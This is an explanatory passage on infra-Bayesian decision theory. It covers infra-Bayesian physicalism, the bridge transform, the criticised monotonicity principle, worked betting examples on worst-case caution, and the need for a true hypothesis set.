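Appel and Kosoy are more concerned with worlds too complex for an agent to model exactly than with noncomputable ones. In one of their examples, a household robot can use ordinary probabilities for its own movements and for objects, but it needs sets of probabilities for people, who may react to the robot in ways it cannot predict.

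### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Universal induction starts from an observer's record, so applying it to a universe requires a rule for finding that record. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposes a theory whose hypotheses describe the outputs of computations and the state of the physical world together. The agent can be uncertain about both.

An operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if a different output from the program would have meant a different physical state. For example, the final state of a calculator that tests whether 91 is prime depends on the answer, but the state of a rock does not. Since an agent is also a program, it can locate itself in a universe by considering whether the universe runs that program.

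*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, an online post from 2025, describes the underlying view as computationalist, meaning that whether something exists depends on whether the universe runs a particular computation, anywhere and in any way. This differs from digital physics, which holds that the universe is itself a computation. Even a noncomputable universe could run some computations, for example on calculators within it.

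### The monotonicity principle

In the original version of infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent can never prefer that the universe run fewer computations. This monotonicity principle implies that the agent cannot give any event negative value, not even the creation of a person who suffers terribly.

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, another online essay, explains the principle by combining worst-case reasoning with the assumption that identical copies of an experience matter less and less as their number grows. An agent that assumes the worst about places it has not observed will assume that they already contain vast numbers of copies of every possible torture. If the badness of N copies is log₂ N, for instance, adding one copy to 2¹⁰⁰ makes things worse by only about 10⁻³⁰. The agent also assumes that good experiences do not exist anywhere else, so creating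 one has its full value. It would therefore torture a newly created person for a hundred years if this got a child an ice cream.

According to a reply in the comments, worst-case reasoning does not imply this by itself. One must also assume, as physicalism does, that any computation might be running somewhere. According to the same reply, this assumption gives the theory useful mathematical properties, but nobody knows whether it is necessary.

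The essay also reports that Kosoy considers the principle a serious problem but has sometimes been willing to accept it, because an agent that creates suffering gives up the chance to create happiness instead. The essay rejects this defence. A better response is to change the theory, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives definitions that do not require monotonicity.

### Is worst-case reasoning too cautious?

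An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst case only within each hypothesis, and it can assign ordinary prior probabilities to the hypotheses themselves. Like most people, it therefore need not plan for the worst thing that could happen, such as having a stroke in the next few seconds. One of its hypotheses might limit the chance of a stroke, and with enough evidence for that hypothesis, the agent would plan accordingly.

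The agent can still miss opportunities if its hypotheses are too vague. Suppose each odd bit independently has a 90% chance of being a 1. An agent whose only hypothesis concerns the even bits will decline bets that would earn it an average of 80 cents each. If it also considers the hypothesis that each odd bit has at least an 80% chance of being a 1, the worst-case average for such a bet is 60 cents, and the agent can learn to make it.

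A comment on the essay about monotonicity raises a different problem, which is that uncontrolled events can help. Random meteorite impacts, for example, could make a minefield safer by setting off some of the mines. Pessimism about uncontrolled events is still often sensible, since random changes to a city or a human body usually do harm. The comment suggests assuming that uncontrolled events push the world towards a random state, not the worst possible one.

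### The need for a true set

Infra-Bayesianism still assumes some realizability, because its guarantees require one of the sets to contain the true law. Kosoy calls this setting "partially realizable".

The set of all probability laws trivially meets the requirement because it contains every possible world, but it guarantees nothing useful. In the betting game, the agent would pass on every bit and win nothing. The real assumption is that the world has some regularity that is worth exploiting and that the agent's class can describe.

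An excellent rule can still fail this test. If a single even bit is 1, the set of laws under which every even bit is certainly 0 does not contain the true law. A weaker hypothesis, under which each even bit is 0 with a probability of at least 99%, could hold despite occasional random exceptions, and a $1 bet on 0 would still be worth at least 98 cents. But the agent's class must include this hypothesis. A larger class is more likely to contain a set that is both true and useful, but it can also be harder to learn, as Kosoy and Pathak's NP-hardness results show.
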